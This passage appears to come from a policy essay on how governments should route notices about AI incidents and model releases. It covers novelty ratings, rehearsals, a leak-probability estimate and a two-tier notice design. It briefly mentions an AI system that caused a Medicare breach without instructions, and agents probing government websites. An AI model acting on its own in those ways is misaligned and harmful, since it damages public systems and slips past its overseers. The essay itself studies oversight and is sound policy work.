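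A simple fix would be to rate damage and novelty separately and act on the higher rating. Staff could judge novelty with three questions. Did an AI system do this without instructions? Has the government handled a similar case before? Would another department have to decide something even if no harm had occurred? For the Medicare breach the answers were yes, no and yes, so staff following this rule would have sent the news to ASD and the minister's office on the day somebody read it.

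Incident notices lose their novelty, though. OpenAI has already sent so many that ministers don't need a call about every one. Experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted also worried about dangers that grow in small steps, none of which looks new. An agency that responds only to surprises would miss them, so somebody should read the low-rated notices together every month or so and look for a trend, such as agents probing more and more government websites.

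Finally, **rehearsals** show whether the people on the list would do what the plan assumes. Before launching its portal, ENISA tested it with national teams and selected manufacturers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers meet the relevant agencies regularly and run crisis simulations with them. The simplest exercise is to send a clearly marked test notice at night and record when the last office confirms receipt. This would let the government discover long delays before a real break-in.

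### Do more recipients mean more leaks?

They probably do, and companies have good reason to care. O'Brien and colleagues list the fear of leaks, with the loss of trade secrets and reputation that could follow, among the main reasons why developers don't tell governments more. If each of $n$ offices has the same independent chance $p$ of leaking a notice, the chance that at least one of them leaks is

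$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance $p$ of any one office leaking the notice is one in a thousand. The chance of a leak is then about 0.5% with 5 recipients, 5% with 50, and 18% with 200. Art Manion knew of few leaks at the CERT Coordination Center, which suggests the real chance per office may be far lower. But his cases mostly concerned flaws in other companies' products, and a reporter might work harder to get news of OpenAI's next model.

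Most of those 50 offices don't need the sensitive part, so the government could split the notice into two levels. Heron's might look like this:

| | What it contains | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice | A model that can write working attacks on common server software; public release planned for 1 March; the office to call with questions | About 50 offices, including cyber agencies, the health department, ministers' offices and state emergency agencies |
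| Full notice | The developer's name, test results, safeguards, the known way around them and the early customers | About five offices that test the model or decide what to ask of the developer |

With the same illustrative $p$, the short notice has a 5% chance of leaking and the full one has a 0.5% chance. With the short notice, a hospital agency can still arrange staff for March, and its officials know whom to ask for more. A short notice would also have helped with the restricted report on airport screening, which the agency responsible for the screening couldn't see.

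The Cyber Resilience Act already allows something similar. The manufacturer can ask for a delay in exceptional cases, such as when spreading the details would create a serious risk. ENISA then gets only partial information, including that a report exists, which product it concerns and the general nature of the attack. The national team can also withhold the report from other countries. In December 2025 the European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays.

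One objection to this arrangement is that a short notice may tell people just enough to worry them, and the withheld details may come out anyway. When Dan Kaminsky announced the DNS flaw in 2008 without its details, they came out within 13 days. This is less of a problem for a release notice, which describes no flaw. The bigger danger is that a guess about the developer's name could move share prices or attract thieves. Leaving the name out offers limited protection because there are so few companies at the frontier.

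The other objection is that the five offices may never share the rest. Whoever holds the full notice can always find a reason to wait, as the CIA did with the hijackers' names. It would help to give each office the right to request the details it needs and to receive either those details or a written refusal within two days. All restrictions on sharing the developer's name and the release date could end when the model goes on sale.

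Omitting sensitive details is safer than restricting access to them. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out of the reports a model's architecture, datasets and training methods, which a thief would want and defenders don't need. But they would include the location and provider of the computers that trained the model. I would leave that out too if the notice were going to 50 offices, because a hospital has no use for it and a thief could use it to work out where to look.

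### One report or 52

A new reporting rule can make routing worse if it only adds another form. In September 2023 a council led by the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 existing or proposed federal requirements to report cyber incidents, according to *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*, a blog post by the security company Bright Defense. Companies had complained that overlapping rules could confuse their staff during a crisis.

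The count covers rules for different kinds of companies. A bank and a pipeline operator, for example, report to different agencies, so neither has to file anything close to 52 forms. Some duplication is also useful, because if a company reports to two agencies and one loses the report, the other still has it. Duplication becomes a problem when the same few engineers have to stop an attack and also describe it in several formats with different deadlines.

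The department made four recommendations to federal agencies and three proposals to Congress to reduce the overlap. *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, by Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that these measures could help standardise reporting if the government carried them out well. Progress has been slow. CISA's proposed rule would exempt a company from reporting to CISA if it had already reported to another agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. In June 2026, Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* found few details about progress on those agreements. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that Congress had wanted CIRCIA to be "the one, not just one another one".

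A government can excuse a company from reporting to a second office only if the first office reliably forwards the report. Without agreements to forward reports, each agency has a reason to insist on its own copy.

AI developers are heading for the same difficulty. In the Ohio example, Heron's developer might owe four notices, and a federal duty could add a fifth. But all three states can accept a strict enough federal rule in place of their own, as long as New York's office gets a copy. A federal portal could automatically send copies to that office, CISA and the health department, so the engineers dealing with the break-in would have to describe it only once.
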